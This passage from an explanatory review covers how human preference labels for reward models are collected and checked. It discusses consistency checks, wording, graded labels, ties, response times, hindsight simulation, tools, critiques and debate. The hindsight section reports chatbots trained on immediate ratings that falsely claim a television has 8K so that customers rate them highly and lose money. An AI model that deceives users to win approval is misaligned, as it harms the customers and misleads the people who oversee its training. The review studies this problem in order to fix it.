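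The 68% repeat rate could reflect weak preferences or a mixture of firm preferences and guesses. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if raters had an 80% chance of choosing their favourite each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or if they had fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. A third round wouldn't help tell these apart, because in both cases we would expect raters to make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs. With four rounds, we would expect an even split on 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second.

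The distinction affects how developers should judge a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices and notes that this is close to the 73.9% repeat rate. If raters guess on some pairs and have fixed preferences on the rest, 73.9% is the highest expected accuracy for any model. If they have equally strong but imperfect preferences on every pair, a model that always predicted the favoured answer would be right about 85% of the time, which leaves much more room for improvement.

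### What consistency checks can diagnose

Developers can check raters' consistency during ordinary labelling by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't just remember the earlier answer. In their example, 500 extra labels at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, but even with 20, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points for someone who is 68% consistent. That may be precise enough to identify someone who answers at random on easy pairs, but not to rank ordinary raters.

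| Check | What a changed choice may mean | What can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same pair later | No preference, a weak preference, carelessness or a change of mind | Always choosing the left answer |
| Reverse the order of the answers | A habit of choosing one side, or any cause of a changed repeat | Always choosing the longer answer |
| Reword the same question | Sensitivity to wording, or a real difference in meaning | A misunderstanding that both wordings share |
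| Ask about related items | No coherent view, or a relevant difference between the items | A consistent view of the wrong quality |

Showing raters the same pair again later, with the answers in reverse order, tests whether delay or position affects their choices. If a rater's choice stays the same, neither seems to matter much. If it changes, the developer can't tell which was responsible without also repeating some pairs in their original order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this check when raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. But these were descriptive judgments, so they don't show that preferences would be equally stable.

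Rewording requires more care because it can change the task. For example, adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy introduces a second criterion. Rewording can affect labels even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced chance-corrected agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

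Consistency also doesn't make a label correct. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a language model reproduced its own judgments of research papers more closely than people reproduced theirs, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time. The rater who picks the longer answer, whichever president it names, could likewise pass every repeat and reversed-order check.

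These checks also can't detect that raters interpret "helpful" differently if each rater applies their own interpretation consistently. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether particular items work differently across groups. A few interviews could reveal that one rater rejected the reassuring reply about the rash because it contained too little information, while another chose it because she thought the question was about comfort.

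## How the question is asked

A developer who finds that raters interpret "helpful" differently can rewrite the question. Wording is part of elicitation, which also includes the instructions, rater training, the answer scale and anything else that shapes how a rater gives a judgment. Elicitation is easy to change, and some changes greatly affect people's choices. But labels don't always produce a better reward model when raters agree more or follow the developer's formula more closely.

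### What instructions leave open

Developers often ask raters to choose the more helpful, honest and harmless answer. Suppose a patient asks about a poor prognosis, and one answer is blunt and complete while the other is gentle and vague. The rater has to decide which principle matters more, and two conscientious raters may decide differently. Buyl and others (2025), cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that raters have substantial discretion in interpreting such principles and often disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating preference labels as survey answers, which depend on how the survey was designed.

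Raters may also use this freedom to teach the system. In two papers by Treiman, Ho and Kool, also cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes went against their own judgment to teach it a norm. The 2024 paper, *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Participants who knew their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money.

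A rater who labels with training in mind shows what she wants the system to learn. For example, someone who enjoys flattery might reject a flattering answer because she doesn't want an assistant that flatters everyone. Her label is better evidence of her considered preference than of her immediate reaction. It could be worse evidence of correctness if she wants assistants to sound careful and picks a hedged answer that names the wrong president.

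### Clearer instructions and separate scores

More specific instructions leave raters less to decide. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) had three experts judge each AI answer to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some of them flagged doubtful points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't make this clear. The researchers then told the experts to look only for major errors, and to count major omissions as well, so that "this is a photo of a person" would no longer pass as a detailed caption. The share of correctness judgments on which all three experts agreed rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

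If each expert is right with probability p and their errors are independent, all three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. The rise in agreement from 61% to 75% would then mean that accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%. But Yasunaga and colleagues don't report testing the new instructions against known answers, and the instructions also changed what counted as correct. Suppose half the experts notice a small factual slip in an answer. They disagree about it under the old instructions but may all let it pass under the new ones. Agreement would then rise, but every label would be wrong if the developer wants small slips to count.

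The same project shows how much the definition of correctness can matter. For mathematics and specialist knowledge, the experts had to judge the reasoning as well as the final answer. They found flaws in about 40% of the responses that had reached the right answer. Raters who checked only the final answer would have marked these flawed responses as correct.

Another approach is to have annotators score separate qualities before they choose. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) randomly divided 200 pairs of AI-written texts into two groups. For one group, three annotators gave only an overall preference. For the other, they first scored each text on how well it followed the request and on its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic. They agreed more on the separate qualities than on overall preferences given directly, and scoring the qualities first also raised agreement on the overall choice.

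With only 200 pairs, a difference of a few percentage points in overall agreement could be due to chance. Giving raters a list also risks narrowing what they think about. Quan's five qualities don't include factual accuracy. That may be fine for creative writing, but raters who used the same list for the question about South Africa's president might agree more while paying less attention to the name.

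Neither project shows that higher agreement meant higher accuracy. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to the old or new version of the question and giving both groups pairs with gold answers.

### Steering choices in a delivery game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check this better because they had taught their raters the true reward in the delivery game. They tried to get people to choose according to a particular scoring rule, usually partial return (the total reward within a clip) or regret (how much worse the clip's moves were than perfect play). They then measured both the choices and the rewards learned from them.

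In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return displayed beside it, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each person labelled 35 to 50 pairs, and nobody was told to use the numbers. This was a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the true reward.

The second experiment tested training, with 10 people in each condition and 50 pairs per person. The trained groups learned to calculate partial return or regret under plain names such as "score so far" and "biggest possible final score". They then judged 18 practice pairs, 12 of them with feedback. People trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far, while untrained people said which path they preferred, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of changing the question.

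In a follow-up, the researchers gave new participants the same training, then asked them to judge a spaceship game with different rewards. In another experiment, with nine people in each condition, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret.

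The final experiment used the version of the game with random tunnels. The researchers asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the rewards so far and the prospects at the end of the clip. Ten others got the decision-making question, and another 10 got the neutral one.

The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule and whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did.

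| Change | Intended rule | Matching choices: control → changed | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Number displayed | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
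| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Rewards plus prospects | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

Showing people a number or training them had large effects on their choices. Changing the question alone had a smaller effect, and only the question about immediate outcomes clearly moved choices towards the intended rule. The decision-making question may have had little effect because people already tended to choose by regret when asked which path they preferred.

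Wording can also have unintended effects. In the game with tunnels, the researchers designed the "start with" question to encourage a rule other than regret, but it made choices fit regret significantly better by their main statistical measure. They had chosen the questions for the earlier experiment by voting among themselves. Voting is a reasonable way to produce candidate questions, but it doesn't replace testing them on raters.

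People could follow a rule without agreeing with it. After training for the original game, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they were taught on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the spaceship game, people trained on regret again agreed with their rule more, but they found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue stopped the regret training from carrying over.

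The evidence is weaker than the number of labels suggests. Most conditions had nine or ten raters, and the statistical tests treated each label as a separate observation, although one person's labels are likely to reflect the same habits. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred a clip that ended in the worst possible outcome. This removed 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first wording experiment, so a developer who kept everyone might see weaker effects.

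### Why following the formula made the rewards worse

Training labelers to choose by partial return changed their choices as intended, but their labels produced worse rewards than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in partial return. If every clip lasts three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for each move adds 6 to both clips' partial returns and changes no choice. The labels therefore fit both the true reward, which takes away 1 point per move, and a false one that gives 1 point per move, under which the best policy is to drive around forever.

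A pair where one clip reaches the goal after two moves reveals the error, because the extra points are then 4 for one clip and 6 for the other. In the training experiment, only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs where one clip reached the goal early, the partial-return model produced near-optimal policies more often.

But the trained and untrained groups had labelled the same 500 pairs, so the shortage alone can't explain why the trained group did worse. A likely reason is that the untrained raters leaned towards regret, and fitting partial return to regret-based choices can still preserve the best policy. The training made raters follow partial return more closely, which may have removed a helpful mismatch between how they chose and how the reward was fitted.

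Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all their training interventions led to better rewards, but their own table of results contradicts this. The claimed improvements also call for some caution, because the researchers judged them by looking at performance curves. In two cases, the rewards improved even though the share of matching choices didn't rise.

Some of the gains from displaying a number may have come from differences in the pairs each group labeled. The researchers had collected extra pairs designed to fix the weakness in partial return, and these made up about 46% of the labels in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group.

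Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels with different questions, so that a developer doesn't have to choose a single rule. Asking about immediate outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while asking about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Ratings, comparisons and degrees of preference

For single chat answers, these scoring rules mostly coincide, and the answer scale matters more in practice. Raters can express different preferences when they score each answer separately than when they choose between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI raters. People tended to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when they compared answers side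 by side. Models trained on comparisons beat models trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but not when evaluators rated them.

Even when raters grade how much better one answer is, developers often discard the detail. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3. Meta collected four grades of preference for it, then merged "significantly better" with "better" and dropped "slightly better" and "marginally better".

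Liu and colleagues propose giving each grade a number Z between 0 and 1. For example, Z could be 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for "the same" and 0 for "B is better". With d again standing for the score difference, the loss for one label becomes

loss = −Z · log σ(d) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−d)

Training on a label changes the score difference between A and B in proportion to Z − p, where Z is the label's target value and p is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. If the model already predicts 80%, an ordinary label for A (Z = 1) still increases the difference, but a "slightly better" label (Z = 0.75) reduces it, because Z − p is −0.05.

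This works only if, for every pair, the average value of Z equals the share of people who prefer A. If that share is 80%, 60% of raters answering "A is better" and 40% answering "the same" would meet this condition, because the average is 0.8. Liu and colleagues compare this to Francis Galton's report of a competition in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the truth. But their condition is about what people prefer, so it can hold even if people share a mistaken belief about which answer is correct.

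The average of graded labels can easily differ from the share of people who prefer a response, even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose everyone slightly prefers response A to response B. If raters can only choose A or B, they all choose A, and the average is 1, which matches the share who prefer A. On the graded scale, they all choose "slightly better", and the average is 0.75. The graded labels may still describe the strength of their preference better.

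Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This gives the label a clear meaning, but raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Non-experts may have little idea what other people prefer, even when they know what they like themselves.

When the condition holds, finer grades reduce random error. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and raters use only the grades on either side of 0.8. The variance of a single label is 0.16 on a two-level scale, 0.06 on a three-level scale and 0.01 on a five-level scale with steps of 0.25. The average label is 0.8 in every case, so with unlimited labels the model would learn the same score difference from all three scales. With fewer labels, the model has less noise to fit on the finer scales. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Rademacher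 complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Under their condition, this complexity is never higher with graded labels than with two-level labels. The result tightens a bound on the model's error but doesn't guarantee that every model will improve.

In one experiment, researchers converted preference probabilities from an existing reward model into labels with two, three or five levels. They trained two small models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

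| Training labels | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. Even exact probabilities improved accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on new pairs from the same source as the training data. The simulated labels met the condition by design, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would use the grades in the same way.

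### Ties and "can't tell"

A tie trains the model to give two answers similar scores. To test how many ties are useful, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 simulated labels. On pairs from the same source as the training pairs, models trained with 25% to 75% ties were 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than models trained with none. Results on RewardBench were mixed. The Gemma model scored 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with 25% and 82.4% with 75%. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

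Ties had a larger effect on the models' confidence. Liu and colleagues measured the average loss against the probabilities that generated the labels. Replacing a quarter of the decisive labels with ties reduced this loss from 1.04 to 0.33 for the Llama model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the Gemma model. The models trained without ties probably spread the scores too far apart.

The Rao–Kupper model treats a tie as a separate outcome instead of half a vote for each answer. It adds a parameter λ that describes how readily raters call a tie:

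P(A over B) = e^r(x, A) / ( e^r(x, A) + λ · e^r(x, B) )

When λ is 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When λ is 1.5 and the scores are equal, raters choose each answer 40% of the time and call a tie 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues consider modeling ties an unnecessary complication, because a reward model has to rank answers and doesn't need to predict ties.

A worked example mostly supports counting each tie as half a vote. Suppose raters follow the Rao–Kupper model, in which λ sets how readily they call ties. If λ is 1.5 and the true score difference is 1.4, they choose A 73% of the time, B 14% and a tie 13%. Counting ties as half votes gives an estimated difference of 1.35, while dropping them gives 1.64. The half-vote method is less accurate when raters call ties very readily. If λ is 3, it gives a difference of only 1.1.

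A "can't tell" answer should be treated differently from a tie, because a tie is evidence that the two answers' scores should be close. If a rater doesn't know who the president is, her "can't tell" gives no evidence about which name is correct, and recording it as a tie teaches the model to score the right and wrong names alike. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept ties and dropped "can't tell" answers. In their training experiment, untrained raters chose "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 for people trained on partial return and 9 for those trained on regret. Teaching raters a clear rule made them more willing to answer, including those who only partly agreed with it.

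### Strength from response times

Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from signals that raters aren't asked to give, such as response time. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some raters are faster than others, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank*, a method by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), therefore compares response times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from the same rater. It uses only the order of the times, so a choice made in four seconds counts as a stronger preference than one made in eight, but not as twice as strong.

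Suppose a rater makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. Write s₁ for the score difference in favour of the chosen answer in the faster comparison, and s₂ for the slower one. Training tries to rank s₁ above s₂, and both above a fixed reference value of 0, by increasing the probability

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, this probability is 0.42. If the values are swapped, it is 0.17. The Bradley–Terry model would give both possibilities the same probability, because it uses only the rater's choices. When a group has only one comparison, the two methods are identical, so developers can mix labels with and without response times.

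In simulations, where stronger preferences did produce faster choices, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance. Shuffling the response times made it much less effective. When all the simulated raters were put into one group, it was only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, which supports comparing each rater's times separately.

The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Response time was not a useful measure of preference strength in that data. They suggest that the recorded times were misleading because raters also had to grade their preferences, judge separate qualities and write justifications. Some of these extra questions may improve the labels, but they make it harder to tell how long the choice itself took.

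The crowdworkers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear did little better. Using them improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked best, improving accuracy by 3.0 points. It also matched Bradley–Terry's final performance with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four judgments.

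Training with random rankings of preference strength still gave higher accuracy on new pairs from MultiPref than the main Bradley–Terry model, apparently because the ranking method reduces overfitting. The random rankings didn't help on RewardBench 2. A developer who tested response times only on data similar to the training data might therefore attribute to them a benefit that came from the training method.

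Response times also can't show why a choice was easy. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will choose fastest when one answer is obviously longer. ResponseRank would treat those choices as her strongest preferences and train the reward model to widen the score gap between the two answers, even if the longer one was factually wrong.

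## Giving raters more information

A rater who can't tell that the longer answer is wrong needs more information, and rewording the question doesn't provide it. A developer can give her sources to check the answers against, show her what an answer led to, give her a critique of it, or let her read arguments from opposing sides. Each kind of help corrects a different mistake and can cause others.

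| What the rater receives | Mistake it can correct | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code | Not knowing a fact | Relying on a bad source, or judging only what she can look up |
| The outcome, real or simulated | Wrongly predicting what an answer leads to | Blaming good advice for bad luck, or believing a faulty simulation |
| A critique of an answer | Overlooking a fault | Believing in a fault that isn't there, or overlooking faults the critic left out |
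| Arguments for both answers | Hearing only one side | Choosing the better-argued answer over the correct one |

### Why immediate feedback rewards raised expectations

The value of advice depends on the decision it leads to, but raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this teaches assistants to raise people's expectations. In their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

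Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 30% chance that a particular model has it. Buying that model is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot tells her that the resolution isn't specified. She would lose 0.4 on average by buying, so she buys nothing and gives a lukewarm rating. A second chatbot claims that the television has 8K. She now thinks this is 95% likely and expects to gain 0.9, so she buys the television and gives a high rating, even though customers like her still lose 0.4 on average.

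Liang and colleagues express the difference as two averages. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K or lacking it, and U(s) the utility that the customer can expect in that state. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to state s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability a simulator assigns to it without seeing the conversation. In terms of the theory of belief-based choice, hindsight replaces b, which the chatbot can raise by making a false claim, with w, which it can't change this way.

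They also prove that, for a rater who chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, seeing more of the real outcome brings her choices closer to those of someone who sees all of it. If she sees N steps after the conversation, the probability that she prefers A lies within

σ( β · ( R_A − R_B ± γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ) ) )

where R_A and R_B are the true total rewards, β is her consistency, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the uncertain term is as large as 9 when she judges immediately. It falls to 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof is about real outcomes, so it doesn't show how well simulated ones work.

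### Training a shop assistant with hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, a customer with one firm requirement chose between three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list of features, some of them marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask. The researchers scored the customer's decision as

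- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that failed the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, for buying something suitable

If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. Buying a television without 8K scores −1.

All the training labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service, either straight after the conversations or after seeing the outcome. With "partial hindsight", it saw only limited information, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement, while with "oracle hindsight" it saw everything. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons.

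The table shows results for a shopping assistant built on Llama-2-7B. Some versions used a reward model, while others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
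| Immediate feedback, reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback with a reward model had almost perfect ratings, but its customers were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The harm was greater with a reward model than with training directly on the labels. Partial hindsight made average utility positive with either method. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and hindsight again improved utility.

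Training on shopping conversations also affected how truthful a model was on other tasks. TrustLLM, a collection of trustworthiness tests, includes questions about false or invented claims. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on these questions was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then tested two Llama-3-8B assistants, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a requirement, asked one assistant about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

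| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned how their purchase turned out, their ratings contained almost no information about which assistant served them better. If the ratings roughly follow normal curves, a random customer of the better assistant would give a higher rating than a random customer of the other one about 49% of the time. After people learned the outcome, this rises to about 71%. Learning this one fact made their ratings more informative, even though they hadn't become shopping experts.

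This is good evidence that hindsight makes people's judgments more informative, but weaker evidence about training on human labels. Liang and colleagues compared the AI judge with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The AI chose the same shop as the majority every time, but with ten scenarios the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. By their description, participants chose based on the conversations and their own decisions, so the comparison tests immediate judgments better than hindsight ones. The majority choice of 30 people is also much more stable than the choice of the single rater behind a typical preference label.

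### Is an inaccurate simulator safe?

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight feedback works even if the model being trained simulates the outcomes itself. The simulator may make mistakes, but these don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the customer's beliefs. They tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate outcomes for its own training. Its simulations were less accurate than the 70B model's, but the assistant trained on them with a reward model still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when trained with the larger simulator and −0.71 when trained on immediate feedback.

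The argument shows that the assistant can't talk the simulator into a false belief, but not that the setup is safe, because the assistant can still steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates. Suppose product P satisfies 70% of buyers and product Q satisfies 50%. If the simulator reports the wrong result at random 20% of the time, it will show satisfaction rates of 62% and 50%. P is still ahead, though by less, and with enough labels the reward model can learn that P is better. If the simulator instead wrongly treats Q as satisfying 80% of buyers, the labels will favour Q, and collecting more of them won't help. The assistant can then give bad advice without saying anything false about the product.

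Simulation therefore removes the error that comes from inflated expectations, but adds the simulator's own consistent errors. In the shop, the simulator mainly had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. Simulating whether a course leads to a job, or whether advice about a rash leads to recovery, would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences unfold in many stages. The developer must also keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because a confident false claim might otherwise distort the simulation too.

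An accurate outcome can still leave out something important. For example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did, so the customer bought it. The outcome showed nothing wrong because it included only the dishwasher she bought, which did have adjustable racks. Showing the rater the alternatives too would have revealed that the customer overpaid by $180.

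### Sources, tools and the Skywork labels

Raters can check for many errors without a simulation by looking up the facts. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts online, but the workers still missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. A stricter procedure may work better. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had fewer than 20 trained annotators label preference pairs from public datasets, and some of the researchers later joined them. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. They could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves.

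The resulting "gold" labels were the reference for comparing four ways to label the same pairs. The last way used retrieval, which added similar pairs and their gold labels to the language model's prompt.

| Who or what labelled the pairs | Match with gold labels: objective pairs | Match with gold labels: subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
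| People and language models | 87% | 77% |
| People and language models, with retrieval | 93% | 84% |

The objective pairs have uncontroversial labels and are often about facts, code or mathematics. The subjective pairs are ones on which people might reasonably differ. Both columns measure agreement with the project's own labels rather than with an independent truth, so people without AI tools weren't necessarily wrong on the 19% of objective pairs where they disagreed with the labels.

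The comparison also favours methods that use AI, because the annotators had often used AI to produce the gold labels. A language model first judged many objective answers correct or incorrect, to save the annotators time. If an annotator accepted a mistaken verdict, anyone who later labelled the pair correctly without AI would count as wrong. The annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, so the results are weak evidence about the hardest comparisons.

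Combining people with language models raised agreement by six points over people alone on objective pairs, but by only one point on subjective pairs, as we would expect if the tools mostly supplied facts. Retrieval raised agreement by about the same amount on both kinds of pair (six and seven points). On subjective pairs, it may have done so by teaching the language model this team's taste.

Liu and colleagues also measured how human labelling affected reward models, which is a better test because the scores come from outside benchmarks. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs. For the first set they saw only the conversation and the two answers, for the second they also had AI-written notes and guidelines on what to look for, and for the third they followed the full procedure with search and AI tools. The reward model's average score rose from 71.0 by 0.4 points with the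 bare comparisons, 1.1 with the notes and guidelines, and 3.2 with the full procedure. Before this test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could easily come from the choice of pairs. The largest gain is harder to explain that way, although the tools may also have made annotators spend more time on each pair.

Filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 in a related test. The project used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

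### Critiques and debates

A search engine helps only if the rater knows what to look up. A critique can point her to a suspicious claim, and an AI can critique every answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines when this works, using AI models as judges. On code and logic tasks whose answers a program could check, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. The paper compares this setup with "consultancy", where the judge gets arguments from only one adviser.

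The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Judges did significantly better with a critic in three of the five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic had no effect on accuracy, and judges checked answers much less often when they had a critique. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

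These judges weren't people, but a human rater could fail in the same way. If she takes the critique on trust, her label only repeats the critic's opinion, which the developer could have got from the critic directly. Some evidence suggests that people can benefit from AI explanations. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) cites an experiment by Schmitt and others in which AI support made crowdworkers significantly more accurate at checking facts. Written explanations helped most, bringing the crowdworkers close to the level of journalists.

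In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that each side will expose false claims by the other that the judge couldn't have found alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy and corrected far more of their beliefs than it reversed. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines, so experiments with AI judges aren't a reliable substitute for testing people.

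Human judges still make many errors after reading a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they judged disputed factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and AI judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% when the debaters knew those backgrounds. All of these judges had read a debate, so these figures don't measure how much debate helped. If a human judge's errors were equally common on both sides, a label with 70.1% accuracy would give 0.12 bits of information about which answer is correct.

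### When help persuades instead

Critiques and arguments are also AI outputs, so a rater may be swayed by their length or confidence instead of their content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a student's grades, credits and background, made a prediction, received an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw an explanation as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a longer text.

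Among the 283 people analysed, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it, which was no better than the AI's own 73%. The published figures imply that out of every 100 predictions, the suggestion led people to correct about 14 and to change about 7 from right to wrong.

The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with their first choice.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
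|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, some AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Text explanations made people much more likely to switch their choices than suggestions alone. But people new to AI switched almost as often when the explanation supported a wrong answer as when it supported a right one, so the explanations didn't help them tell good suggestions from bad ones. The analysis was exploratory and these subgroups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

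Many participants didn't read the explanations closely. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it didn't comply. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that easy case, so they had little reason to read on. Participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

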